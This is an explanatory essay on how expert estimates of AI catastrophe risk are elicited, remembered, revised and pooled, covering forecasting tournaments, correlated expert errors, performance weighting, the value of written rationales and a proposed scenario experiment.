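Skipping the first step and asking Owen afterwards whether the theft had changed his mind would work only if he could remember what he used to think. The students who switched sides on school busing in the 1973 experiment couldn't remember their earlier views. In a 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell, people argued against their own opinions, and their recollections of what they had originally thought correlated highly with what they thought afterwards.

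Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, measured the error in people's memory of their earlier beliefs in two experiments with 245 psychology students in total. At the start of term, the students rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Wolfe and Williams invited back only those with firm views for or against. Six to eleven weeks later, each student read an article of about 1,900 words that argued for one side, rated their belief again, and then tried to circle the number they had originally chosen.

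The table gives the average ratings. Wolfe and Williams reversed the scale for students who believed in spanking, so 1 means the strongest support for the student's original view and 5 means unsure.

| Article | Start of term | After reading | Start of term, as remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing, first experiment | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Opposing, second experiment | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Supporting, first experiment | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
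| Supporting, second experiment | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

On average, students who read an opposing article moved almost 1.8 points towards the other side but remembered moving only 0.44 points, about a quarter of the change.

Part of this error probably arose because Wolfe and Williams selected people who had given extreme answers, and such people tend to give milder ones the next time even if nothing has persuaded them. Even students who read an article they agreed with remembered their earlier views as milder than they had been. Subtracting that group's figures leaves a change of about 1.4 points in the other students' beliefs and 0.9 points in their memories of what they had believed. By this rough calculation, their memories still shifted about two-thirds as far as their beliefs.

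Students who were better at recognising the article's sentences or listing its evidence were no better at remembering their original rating, so paying attention to the article didn't seem to help.

Critics of Bem and McConnell had suggested that the order of the questions explained the result, since someone who has just stated an opinion may feel some pressure to report a past opinion consistent with it. Wolfe and Williams also asked for the current belief first, but they say that varying the order in a later experiment made no difference.

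One explanation comes from the psychologist Michael Ross, who proposed in 1989 that people recall a past view by starting from their current one and adjusting it according to whether they think such views change. Most people assume that their opinions are fairly stable, so they remember having held something close to their current one. But an AI expert who believes that everyone in her field has had to rethink since 2022 might remember a bigger change than she made.

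People sometimes report changes of mind that didn't happen. In several experiments that Wolfe and Williams review, people read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue and said their views had become more extreme, but comparisons of their ratings from before and after mostly didn't show this. An expert's statement about whether an event changed her mind is therefore a poor substitute for dated estimates from before and after the event.

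These students probably had weaker views about spanking than most AI researchers have about AI. Few had children, and Wolfe and Williams suggest that some may have formed a belief only when they filled in the questionnaire, which would leave them little to remember. An expert who has published her estimate can look it up, but many researchers give a probability of extinction only in a 15-minute survey, and they are more like the students.

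### The olympiad gold medal

The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament kept the forecasts, so nobody has to rely on memory. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to this result and to the scores AI achieved on three standard tests.

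| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters were clearly more surprised than the experts. If they had been less worried about AI because they expected slower progress, we might hope to learn from their surprise whether they are now more worried.

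The accuracy study can't show whether forecasters changed their minds when the evidence they named arrived. It compares forecasts from 2022 with what happened later, and the participants' risk estimates also date from 2022. If a superforecaster had multiplied her risk estimate by ten after the gold medal, every figure in the study would be the same.

The Institute also checked whether participants with better short-range records had different views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is a reason not to choose whom to believe about extinction by their accuracy on short-range questions. But the analysis compares different people at one time, whereas a test of updating has to follow the same people over time. The accuracy scores also cover all 38 resolved questions, including ones on hydrogen prices and carbon capture, so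 they don't measure foresight about AI alone.

The 2022 forecasts don't even show how participants should have reacted. Take a superforecaster who gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance and extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance, the typical answers in her group. Her estimate of extinction if AI won gold could consistently have been anything up to about 16.5%, because

2.3% × 16.5% ≈ 0.38%

She could therefore have planned to raise her estimate more than fortyfold or to leave it unchanged. Leaving it unchanged would be reasonable if she had never thought mathematical skill had much to do with the danger. Without a conditional forecast from 2022, nobody can tell whether she later failed to change her mind or had no reason to.

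### The panel's second answers

LEAP follows the same forecasters over time. Its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Forecasters divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

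According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, closing roughly half of the gap between them. In 2025, superforecasters most often named "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome, but nine months later they most often chose "technology of the century".

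This is evidence that forecasters revise their views of AI, and in the direction one would expect after they had underestimated it for several years. But the averages don't show how much individuals moved in both directions. About 15% of participants went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one. Some people may have found the year's news disappointing. Others may have had no settled view and picked somewhat different numbers each time, so it is risky to attribute any one person's change to a particular event.

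In the same wave, the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defined roughly as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that such AI exists, the median expert expected that agreement by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. These were first answers, not revisions, because the panel had so far repeated only the question about AI's importance.

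The Institute's summary of the wave doesn't give the forecasters' reasons for changing their forecasts. Their rationales from 2025 could be more revealing than any new explanation, because they wrote them before they knew what would happen. If some forecasters gave a low forecast in 2025 because of an obstacle that AI has since overcome, they should have raised it more than those who gave an equally low forecast for other reasons. If they didn't, the obstacle probably mattered less to them than they had said.

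Forecasters in the survey predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Comparing answers from before and after that date might show how quickly experts respond to news. But the survey closed three days later, and people who answer just before a deadline may differ from those who answer early.

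### Conditions that have since been met

The clearest case of a named condition coming true concerns biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

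Forecasters expected such capabilities to arrive in about 2030. But within months of the survey, researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of leading virologists on the test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

The 1.5% figure is the risk experts predicted they would estimate once the condition was met. Only a second survey of the same people could show whether their estimates actually rose that far. They might have had good reasons to give a lower estimate. Someone who pictured the condition coming true in 2030 may have imagined AI that was also better at many other things, and doing well on a troubleshooting test isn't the same as being able to help someone build a weapon.

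Contrary evidence soon followed. A company called Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do molecular biology in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports that AI made no significant difference to whether the 153 participants completed a core set of tasks. An expert who raised their estimate to 1.5% after the o3 result could sensibly have reversed part of that increase.

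The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the trial's results before they came out. The forecasters also recorded how different results would change their forecasts of biological risk. This is very close to the ideal test, because the event had a known date and a clear outcome, and it was recent enough that little else should have changed. The remaining step is to compare each person's predicted change with the actual one.

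Mathematics offers another chance to see whether forecasters change their minds. In the summer of 2026, forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which Alexander counts among their underestimates of AI. LEAP members with low forecasts on this subject often pointed out that only one of the problems had been solved in 25 years, and anyone who relied on that argument now has reason to reconsider it.

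Whether they should also worry more about catastrophe depends on their other answers. Suppose an expert gave the median answers in LEAP's ninth wave, a 2% risk of catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Ignoring the possibilities in between, suppose she also thought rapid progress 20% likely. Her overall risk would be 3.6%. If AI's progress in mathematics persuaded her that rapid progress in general was 50% likely, it should rise to 6%:

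(50% × 10%) + (50% × 2%) = 6%

The ninth wave closed on 10 June, before experts could react to what AI did in mathematics later that year. The Institute planned to ask about AI's benefits in the next wave. If a later wave repeated the questions about catastrophe, researchers could compare each expert's new estimate with the one implied by their earlier answers.

The decisive test is to compare how forecasters said they would revise an estimate of AI risk with how they later did. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published that comparison, or a follow-up that asked participants in the 2022 tournament or the 2023 debate about the risk again. Most of the debate's cruxes have until the end of 2030 to resolve, and none seems to have officially resolved yet. The sceptics' best crux was whether the tournament's superforecasters would become much more worried, and researchers can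 only find out by asking them again.

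## How should stated reasons count when expert estimates are pooled or deferred to?

Until somebody publishes that comparison, people who use experts' estimates have to decide what to do with the stated reasons without knowing how accurate those reasons are. What they should do depends on what they want the reasons for.

Suppose an official reads Ruth's argument that dangerous AI systems will arrive before anyone has rules for them. The official can judge the argument by looking up how often companies release new models and how long laws take to pass, whether or not it influenced Ruth. If the official rejected the argument because of the lunch, she would be committing the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by where someone's belief in it came from.

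Another official has no time to check anything and copies Ruth's 8% into a briefing. He is treating her as a witness, so it matters where she got her information. A man who says a car ran a red light may have seen it himself or heard about it from another bystander. He could be right either way, but if he heard it from the bystander, a court that counted both people would be counting one observation twice. Ruth's 8% may be reasonable, since her colleagues may know a lot, but it adds little to their own estimates of 10%.

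Many readers do something in between, finding an argument fairly convincing and then becoming more convinced because an expert accepts it. That makes sense only if the argument affected the expert's estimate. Ruth would have said 8% even if she had never heard the point about regulation, so her number doesn't show how much weight a well-informed person gives that point.

Published rationales mostly suit the official who wants arguments, since organisers such as the Forecasting Research Institute often reward persuasive ones.

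### How many independent experts are there?

Averaging estimates helps because some of the errors cancel out, but errors that the experts share don't cancel. Suppose each expert's error has the same variance *v* (its average squared size, if errors centre on zero), and the average correlation between two experts' errors is *r*. The error of the average of *n* estimates then has a variance of:

*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

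With *k* fully independent experts it would be *v*/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 20 experts whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5, this comes to:

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20 / 10.5 ≈ 1.9

These twenty experts count as slightly fewer than two independent ones. Recruiting more would hardly help, because the effective number can't rise above 1/*r*, which is 2 here. The last column of the table uses the number of experts on LEAP, though nobody knows their real correlation.

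| Average correlation of errors | 5 experts | 20 experts | 339 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 339 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Correlations this high do occur. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) recorded whether each expert on a panel answered too high or too low on questions with known answers. In a nuclear safety study with eight experts, the average correlation was about 0.55, which would make them worth about 1.6 independent experts. Five investment managers forecasting office rents had an average correlation of 0.32, which would make them worth about 2.2. These figures are rough because they ignore the size of each error. Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of their panels. Those were mostly the panels that had answered the most questions, so the tests may have missed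 some dependence in the others.

Nobody can calculate *r* for estimates of AI catastrophe, because the errors are unknown. Some evidence comes from the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so the participants can't all have made the same mistakes. But experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and pooling can't remove an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction. For AI risk, such errors could come from anchoring on published estimates or from the kinds of people who choose to work on the subject.

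A high correlation doesn't mean the experts are wrong. If Ruth's colleagues know more than she does, the lunch may have improved her estimate while making the panel less independent.

Replacing human experts with language models could make the problem worse. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed using language models as simulated experts, partly because human experts are scarce. They warn that the simulated experts' estimates reflect the models' training data. Twenty simulated experts based on one model would probably share most of their errors, however different their personas.

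### What rationales can hide

In principle, good rationales could keep readers from counting the same evidence more than once by showing which evidence the experts share. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, prove this in a mathematical model in which each expert's belief is made up of pieces of evidence, some of which other experts also have. A reader who sees only the experts' numbers can't tell how much of the evidence is new, but one who also sees their rationales can count each piece once.

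For example, suppose an official thinks the chance of some disaster is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and two experts each have evidence that should multiply the odds by four. If their evidence is completely separate, the odds rise to 16 to 99, or about 14%. If both rely on the same leaked test report, the odds rise only to 4 to 99, or about 4%. Now suppose the official has no rationales and guesses that the experts share half their evidence. Under the model, the official should give each expert a weight of 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds. Each expert then multiplies the odds by about 2.5 instead of 4, and the official ends up at about 6%. The two experts count as 1.33 independent ones, as the effective-number formula implies.

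Now suppose both experts relied on the leaked report but sincerely named two other sources. The official would count the report's evidence twice and arrive at 14% instead of the correct 4%, a worse estimate than she would have made without any rationales.

This could easily happen with AI risk. Suppose Ruth writes about slow regulation, one of her colleagues about cyberattacks and the other about AI systems that deceive their developers. A reader would see three lines of evidence, although Ruth got her number from the other two, who may have got theirs from a talk they both attended. Readers can also make the opposite mistake. Two experts might both write that companies can't reliably control their AI systems, one after five years of testing them and the other after a career investigating industrial accidents. Their evidence barely overlaps, but anyone who sorted rationales by topic would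 put them together. Experts who use the same well-known arguments will often sound alike, whatever their estimates are based on.

Srinivasan and colleagues also designed a way to pay for honest rationales. Experts report one at a time to a supervisor, who updates a forecast after each report. Once the outcome is clear, the organiser pays each expert according to how much her report improved the supervisor's forecast. The supervisor must promise in advance to ignore any number without a rationale, because otherwise experts would skip the rationale to save effort. Under the model's assumptions, an expert does best by being honest as long as everyone else is.

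The scheme deals with laziness and lying, but not with sincere mistakes, because the model assumes that every expert knows what her own belief is based on. Ruth could want the payment, try to be honest and still leave out the lunch. The basic version also pays only once the outcome is known, so it can't be used for forecasts of extinction, although Srinivasan and colleagues discuss a variant for questions that never resolve.

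### Should some experts count for more?

Most AI surveys count every respondent equally. Some researchers would rather give more weight to experts who have done well on questions with known answers, or to those who write better rationales.

The best-known way of weighting experts by performance is Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model. Experts answer calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that she is 90% sure contains the answer. She scores high on statistical accuracy if about 90% of the true values fall inside her ranges, and high on informativeness if her ranges are narrow. Her weight is based on the product of the two scores.

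Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 such questions. For about three-quarters of the experts, a standard test would reject their stated uncertainty as inaccurate. When the researchers set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

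They also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck by shuffling answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If they were, the real panel's average accuracy should have been in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in two or three studies, but it was in 20. Cooke invented the method, so independent tests would be welcome, but this is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

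How analysts combine the answers also matters. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, but the average of the experts' medians was 533. The median after combining their full ranges was close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across the studies, averaging medians typically produced an error 46% larger than combining ranges equally, and 65% larger than combining them with performance weights. Cooke and colleagues describe the second figure as a 65% reduction in error, but the reduction is about 39%.

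The evidence supports the method more strongly than it supports any particular set of weights. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, the researchers recalculated the weights using different sets of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it.

AI risk lacks suitable calibration questions. Organisers can ask about test scores or company spending, but skill at forecasting those may not carry over to forecasting catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to long-term risk estimates. Weighting participants by that accuracy would therefore tend to leave the pooled estimate of extinction roughly unchanged, apart from random swings like those in the ice sheet study.

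Comparing each expert with the group can help catch careless answers, but weighting experts by how close they are to the consensus would favour those who share the group's errors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures whether experts who are further from the consensus also report more uncertainty, and notes that this doesn't test their estimates against the truth.

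The evidence for weighting estimates by the quality of their rationales has improved recently. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had a language model score more than 55,000 rationales from a geopolitical tournament on 60 patterns, such as using past data or oversimplifying. The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a whole season. It was better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones. Across seasons, it predicted forecasters' accuracy less well than their accuracy in the previous season did (0.55 compared with 0.70).

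Karvetski and colleagues then tried to improve pooled forecasts by keeping only the top ten or twenty of the first thirty forecasts on each question. Ranking forecasters by the quality of all their rationales that season helped in several versions of the test, but ranking each forecast by its own rationale did little. Most of the outlying forecasts that a bad rationale would help to remove already have little effect on a median. An organiser with one 92-word rationale from each expert can therefore expect little from this method.

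Human readers seem to be worse at predicting accuracy from rationales. In the same tournament, other forecasters' ratings of the rationales had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy. These forecasters favoured long rationales, although length was unrelated to accuracy, and barely penalised extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign. In a later dataset, however, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the language model's scores did.

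Such scores can't be checked for AI catastrophe, because there are no outcomes to compare them with. A program trained on questions about elections and wars might treat an estimate of 0.001% as a sign of overconfidence and give it less weight, which would raise the pooled estimate whether or not the sceptic was right.

For AI risk, equal weights remain the best default, because nobody has shown how to identify the experts who deserve more weight. Reporting groups such as superforecasters and AI researchers separately also helps, because the result then doesn't depend on how many of each the organisers recruited. None of these weighting schemes corrects for shared information. If Ruth and her colleagues all write excellent rationales and do well on the calibration questions, weighting by either measure will give their one conversation even more influence.

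### Asking people what others will say

Organisers can try to correct for shared information without asking for reasons. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a method by Palley and Soll (2019) in which people give their own estimate and predict the average of everyone else's. An algorithm uses both answers to work out how much of the information is shared.

Suppose a large panel estimates what percentage of companies had a serious AI accident last year. Everyone has read a report that puts it at 10%. Each person has also seen private evidence, which averages 20% across the panel, the correct figure. They all give the report and their own evidence equal weight, so the average estimate is 15%. The report counts far too much in that average because it is a single source that everyone has used.

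When they predict each other's answers, they know that the others have read the report, but have to guess at the others' private evidence. Their best guess is their own estimate, which averages 15%. The average prediction is therefore halfway between 10% and 15%, or 12.5%. The organisers see only the 15% and the 12.5%. People expect others to be lower than themselves, which suggests that the shared information is pulling the average down. With these weights, the correction is:

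(3 × 15%) − (2 × 12.5%) = 20%

This method doesn't need people to give reasons, but they must know roughly what information they share. If Ruth doesn't realise that lunchtime conversations like hers have influenced half the panel, she will predict the others' answers badly, and the correction could be in the wrong direction.

A bigger obstacle for AI risk is that the method assumes people disagree because they have seen different evidence. But Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk. Srinivasan and colleagues' model has the same limitation, since it assumes that everyone would agree if they had the same evidence.

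The 2022 tournament used people's predictions of each other for a different purpose, to motivate effort on questions that won't resolve for decades. Its method, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. This doesn't correct for shared information, and could increase forecasters' reliance on it if everyone expects the others to stay close to a published figure.

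### Should governments use these probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't rely on any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI:

- She can use past cases, as car insurers do. But nothing that has happened so far is similar enough to human extinction from AI.
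- She can use a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. No comparable theory covers technology and politics.
- She can use her own judgment and point to her record. But a good record on elections says little about extinction, and scores barely detect people who exaggerate very small risks.

The essay supports the last claim with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows them too but never gives a probability below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. If they forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better logarithmic score. This number depends heavily on the events being different. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 questions would be enough if both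 forecasters answered the same ones, or about 1,000 if every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%. Exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than the essay suggests, though 1,000 resolved questions about rare events is still far more than most forecasters ever answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think pooling helps, since forecasters may share biases. They also argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, unlike someone who predicts horse races. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a range of risk estimates, and oppose restricting AI development. They are happy for forecasters to predict nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs.

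Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people will make claims about the future anyway, and that words such as "negligible" are even less clear than numbers. Numbers also let people follow changes in a forecast. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Metaculus forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of an invasion from 34% in mid-December 2021 to about 70% by 11 February, while news articles contradicted each other.

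One of Hickman's examples shows both the value of numbers and how easily people get them wrong. She imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers contradict each other, because the attack scenario alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated total. If the person had said "extremely unlikely" and "rather more likely", nobody could have spotted the mistake.

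A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty weakens arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI would probably increase it. They put the burden of proof on people who want to limit freedom, which is a reasonable political principle. But that principle can't show that the risk is low, and it doesn't justify their prediction about restrictions.

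Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability of doom doesn't show. Sarma and colleagues also recommend asking how forecasts would differ under different policies, and treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for instead of precise probabilities. Jackson and colleagues suggest that risk models could be useful even if their totals differ, as long as they rank the possible safety measures in the same order. These seem like better ways to use the estimates than producing a headline figure, though experts who share a mistaken assumption could agree on the wrong ranking.

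### If the reasons are unreliable too

An estimate can be right even when the stated reasons for it are unreliable. The doctors in Plymouth who misdescribed how they prescribed may still have prescribed well. If a forecaster has a long record on similar questions, readers can rely on that record and ignore what she says about her methods. No such record exists for extinction from AI, so readers deciding whether to trust her number have to rely mostly on her reasons. If those reasons don't describe where the number came from, readers have very little basis for deferring to it. This problem applies equally to estimates of 0.01% and 20%.

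It also weakens part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They read the tournament's rationales, found speculation instead of quantitative models, and concluded that the forecasters had no special knowledge. But if rationales are a poor record of what drives estimates, weak rationales are poor evidence that the forecasters knew nothing useful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention that people have a limited ability to explain their intuitions. Still, an official can't do much with knowledge that the forecasters can't explain and nobody can test.

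Their political argument is largely unaffected, because a government that restricts AI needs to give the public good arguments, which don't have to be the ones that first persuaded its advisers. Their advice that forecasters clearly explain the process and evidence behind every forecast is harder to follow. Ruth could do this for an estimate she had calculated, but not for her 8%, which she would sincerely attribute to slow regulation.

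## How can an elicitation get closer to the real reasons?

The organisers of Ruth's panel could have learned more about why she gave an estimate of 8% by varying the facts they showed her and watching how her estimate changed, or by asking for her reasons at a different time. But asking for reasons can change an estimate, so it helps to know how large that effect is before asking for more of them.

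### Does giving reasons change the answer?

The best-known evidence comes from *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), in which 49 students rated strawberry jams that trained experts had already assessed. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, taken from a book by Newell and Shanks, reports that the ratings of students who analysed their reasons had a correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.55 for the other group.

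In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses, and again those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons leads people to base their choices on poor criteria.

Newell and Shanks are wary of the jam study because most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have mixed up the jams. Five students in an early version explained each jam straight after tasting it and agreed more with the experts, though that sample is too small to prove much. The students' ratings also closely matched their written reasons, perhaps because the students wanted to look consistent.

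That match complicates the question of whether stated reasons are real. If writing about a jam's fruitiness changed a student's rating, then fruitiness did influence the new rating and her explanation of it was accurate, but it didn't explain the opinion she would have had otherwise. Similarly, if Ruth had written her rationale before choosing a number, the argument about slow regulation might have influenced that number. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that when thinking about reasons changes someone's attitude, the new attitude may be better informed, but they argue that the change can also do harm.

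Forecasts are a fairer comparison for AI risk than judgments of jam, because they can be checked against what happens. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful* describes an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine in which self-described basketball experts predicted the last-sixteen games of the US college tournaments in 1995 and 1996. Those who listed three reasons for each prediction picked 65.2% of the winners, compared with 70.4% for those told to go with their gut. The betting market was right 78.1% of the time. The gap between the two groups is less than half a game in a round of eight, and because everyone predicted the same few games, a couple of odd results could have produced it.

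Other researchers have found that listing reasons can reduce overconfidence, at least when people look for reasons both for and against. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. Without listing reasons, they were 72% confident on average but right only 63% of the time. When they first listed every reason they could find for and against each answer, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about nine percentage points to three.

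A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons produced the effect. Each person answered some questions without giving reasons, then answered others under one of three instructions.

| Instruction | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Give one reason for your answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| Give one reason against it | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
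| Give one of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

In a study by Koriat and colleagues, only the people who gave a reason against their answer clearly improved the match between their stated probabilities and how often they were right. Their overall overconfidence also fell, but by so little that it could be chance. They found the task hard, and the researchers excluded 11 of them for writing mostly reasons in favour. A rationale box usually prompts people for reasons in favour, which they seem to think of anyway.

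In the first experiment, Koriat and colleagues also compared people's confidence with how strong they considered their own reasons. Confidence rose with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02). So having to look for objections may have made people less confident, regardless of which objections they found. An AI expert who writes "on the other hand, governments might act quickly" may have given that possibility no weight in their estimate.

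This study alone doesn't justify making every AI expert write a counterargument. *Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) reports that later researchers had difficulty replicating the study. Its own two experiments reduced overconfidence in another way, by having people judge each answer as if it were the only one on offer. It also isn't clear what would count as a contrary reason for Ruth, since some arguments imply that 8% is too high and others that it is too low.

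Rewarding people for their reasons has a clearer drawback. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment with 1,850 people in a ten-month geopolitical forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned most of the forecasters to be scored on accuracy alone, on process alone, or on both equally. The process score depended on how useful other forecasters found a person's explanations and how far the person did things associated with accuracy, such as updating often.

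The accuracy group's pooled forecasts had an average error score of 0.28 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, compared with 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.33 for the process group. On a yes-or-no question, the gap between the accuracy and process groups is roughly the difference between giving 63% and 59% to the outcome that occurred. However, the process group's explanations were more useful to other people making forecasts. An organiser who rewards explanations may therefore get better justifications but slightly less accurate forecasts.

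An expert will also find it harder to write what the people judging her rationale want to read if she doesn't know what they think about AI. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) points out that intelligence analysts may or may not know the views of the people they answer to before they submit their work.

Organisers could test whether asking for reasons changes the estimates on their own panel. They could randomly assign a third of the experts to give only a number, a third to give a number and then reasons, and a third to give reasons and then a number. If all three groups gave similar estimates, that would show that asking for reasons has little effect on the number. LEAP asks everyone for a rationale, so its results can't show whether writing one changes the forecast.

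### A scenario experiment for AI risk

A more direct way to find out what moves an expert is to change the facts and see what happens to her estimate. Researchers have done this with doctors and imaginary patients, but nobody appears to have published a full version for AI catastrophe. It could work like this:

1. The organisers record the expert's ordinary estimate and rationale before she sees any scenarios.
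2. They write scenarios set in 2030 that vary four things: how fast AI has improved, whether tests suggest that developers can control it, whether governments have passed strict rules, and whether her peers put the risk at about 1% or about 10%.
3. Two versions of each make 16 combinations. She reads all 16 in random order and gives a probability of catastrophe by 2100 for each, without going back.
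4. She divides 100 points among the four considerations to show how much each one counted.
5. The organisers fit weights to her 16 answers and compare them with her points.

The organisers should fit the weights in log-odds instead of percentages. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). On this scale, doubling the odds always counts the same, whether an expert starts at 0.1% or 10%. In percentages, a sceptic who went from 0.1% to 0.2% would seem hardly to have reacted. The model is:

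ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + *b*₄*x*₄

Each *x* is 1 if that consideration is in its worrying version and 0 if it is in its reassuring one. Each *b* is the resulting change in log-odds, and *b*₀ is her log-odds when every consideration is reassuring.

Suppose Ruth does this. She estimates a 1% risk in the scenario where everything is reassuring, so *b*₀ is ln(1/99), or −4.60. Fast progress triples her odds, so its weight is ln 3, or 1.10. The other weights are calculated the same way.

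| Consideration | Effect on her odds | Weight in log-odds | Fitted share | Ruth's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | × 3 | 1.10 | 38% | 30 |
| Evidence on control | × 2 | 0.69 | 24% | 20 |
| Government response | × 1.2 | 0.18 | 6% | 45 |
| Peers' opinion | × 2.5 | 0.92 | 32% | 5 |

Ruth was roughly right about speed and control. She greatly overstated the importance of governments, the subject of her original rationale, and gave almost no weight to her peers, who counted for about a third.

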